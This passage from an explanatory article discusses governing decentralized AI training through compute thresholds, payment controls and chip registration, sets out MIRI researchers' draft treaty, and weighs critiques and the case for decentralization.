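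Payment controls would target the owners of the machines. Miners have to sell tokens to pay for electricity and rent, usually through exchanges that a government can regulate. If exchanges refused a network's token, many miners would probably leave. Like halting a blockchain, this is a blunt measure, because acting against one model would hurt everyone who earns or holds the token.

To find secret projects, Rahman suggests looking at spending instead. Anti-money-laundering investigators already look for people who split large payments into small ones to avoid bank reporting rules, and the same methods could reveal large undisclosed purchases of chips. In a token network, no single buyer needs to make a large purchase, but the payments to miners are public.

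### A treaty that registers small clusters

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, combine many of these measures in a draft treaty. They want to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can make it safe, which they think might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It sets three levels for training new models:

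- up to 10²² FLOP, no permission needed
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, approval and monitoring
- above 10²⁴ FLOP, prohibited

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B, Consilience and Covenant-72B would all have needed approval, and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal.

To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing chips and track new ones. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, which do as many operations per second as about 18 H100s, so each would have had to move its machines into a monitored facility.

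Rahman recommends that a cluster also count if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model a node can train, and chips with the same speed can have very different amounts of it. Rahman estimates that the extra rule would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. The developer would also need roughly five times as many nodes for the same quality, giving informants and inspectors more to find. A May 2026 version of the treaty already includes this limit.

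Rahman says the memory rule would not affect ordinary servers and research workstations, but that depends on their age. A new server with eight B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which exceeds the limit. According to Hyperdimensional, most universities have no more than a few hundred AI chips, shared by the whole faculty. Many universities would have to place their main cluster under international monitoring, even if nobody there had ever trained a large model.

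Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak commercial or military secrets. They also accept that no government is ready to sign it, so they propose starting with measures that build trust between countries. They base their case on the danger of extinction, arguing that even a 10% chance would justify these drawbacks and that many experts put the risk at around that level. A reader who thinks the risk is much smaller, or who worries mainly about misuse, will find it harder to accept monitoring of every cluster of this size.

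The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make AI more capable. Scher and colleagues consider it necessary because the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. A cluster limit would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s would drop below two after two years and below one after three. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers, which the group considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Registering chips therefore can't contain a fixed level of ability for long unless progress in training methods also slows.

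Critics also doubt that governments could safely use the powers the treaty would give them. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This answers the objection only for readers who expect someone to build a superintelligence soon, because the treaty's controls would exist whether or not that happened.

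Another objection is to the comparison with nuclear treaties, which Scher and colleagues often make. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay that doesn't discuss the proposed treaty, argues that AI chips have many more uses than uranium. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can check that a country uses it only for electricity. The proposed treaty partly answers this objection by letting owners keep their chips and run existing models on them, but inspectors would then have to tell permitted from forbidden computing. Reinforcement learning makes that especially difficult because much of it consists of ordinary inference.

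### Whether computing power is still the right target

Ball argued in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that compute thresholds fail whether or not governments adjust them. He said a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper, while a rising one misses models that get equally good results with less compute. He noted that some models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks 18 months after GPT-4's release. He recommended that officials assume they don't control AI and build institutions that can cope with it. He warned that trying to control AI might drive its development underground, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade.

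Ball did see a short-term use for thresholds in making the few largest companies tell the government their plans. The American state laws now do something close to this. The stronger reply to him is that coping may not be enough, because Scher and colleagues argue that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. If they are right, a government that waits for a dangerous model before adapting may act too late.

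Transformer's March 2025 article argued that decentralized training was less of a concern because frontier runs need large sites and few companies can afford them. This still holds for frontier models, but it is less reassuring about dangers that don't require one. The article also warned that reinforcement learning might change the situation because it requires less communication, and Prime Intellect began training INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning a month later.

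Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, so they think controls on compute will remain useful. They also want governments to strengthen society's defenses, because some AI capabilities will spread despite the controls. Their view fits the training runs so far better than the prediction that compute thresholds will become obsolete or the hope that chip controls will be enough.

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech rejects the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he writes that "AI" is a combination of computers, networks, data and software that has been developing for decades, not a new technology. According to a conference summary of the work, what most people call AI governance presumes control over chips, the internet, cloud companies, data and software. On this view, a government that tries to govern AI as such ends up trying to govern nearly all computing,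 which no government can realistically do.

Today's compute governance covers only a few kinds of very expensive chips from a handful of companies and leaves most computing alone. But Mueller's objection gets stronger as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Scher's group expects the same trend to lead to the monitoring of home computers, and proposes restricting research to prevent that. Scher's group and Mueller therefore agree more than they seem to about where chip controls lead if progress continues, but disagree about whether to stop the progress or give up the controls.

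### The case for decentralization

All of these measures would do some harm if decentralized AI turns out to be good for society, and there are serious reasons to think it could be. A few companies now decide what the most capable models can do and who may use them. Kryś and colleagues think cheap models owned by many people could protect individuals and countries from losing economic and political influence. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, who support compute governance, also warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that it could introduce new risks for society.

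Jack Clark of Anthropic has called decentralized training a "political technology". In April 2025 he wrote in Import AI that it "will alter the political economy of superintelligence" because it increases the number of groups that can train large models. He predicted a run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant-72B was finished only three months later, so his technical forecast was good. The political effect is less certain. Bittensor has spread the work of training among many owners, but a few people can still change its rules. Such a network moves power away from the large AI companies but does not necessarily distribute it widely.

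Decentralized training might also allow the use of private data. People and companies hold vast amounts of text, video and sensor readings that they don't want to give to an AI developer. Kryś and colleagues point out that each owner could train on its own data and send only updates to the model. Hospitals in several countries, for example, could improve a shared medical model without moving patient records across borders. The largest runs haven't tested this. In Covenant-72B, the network assigned participants their training text.

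Rules could allow such projects by applying only above a certain size or by exempting approved research, as the treaty exempts some specialized uses of AI. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and society can build adequate defenses. Covenant-72B adds very little danger by this standard, because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can already download a much better one.
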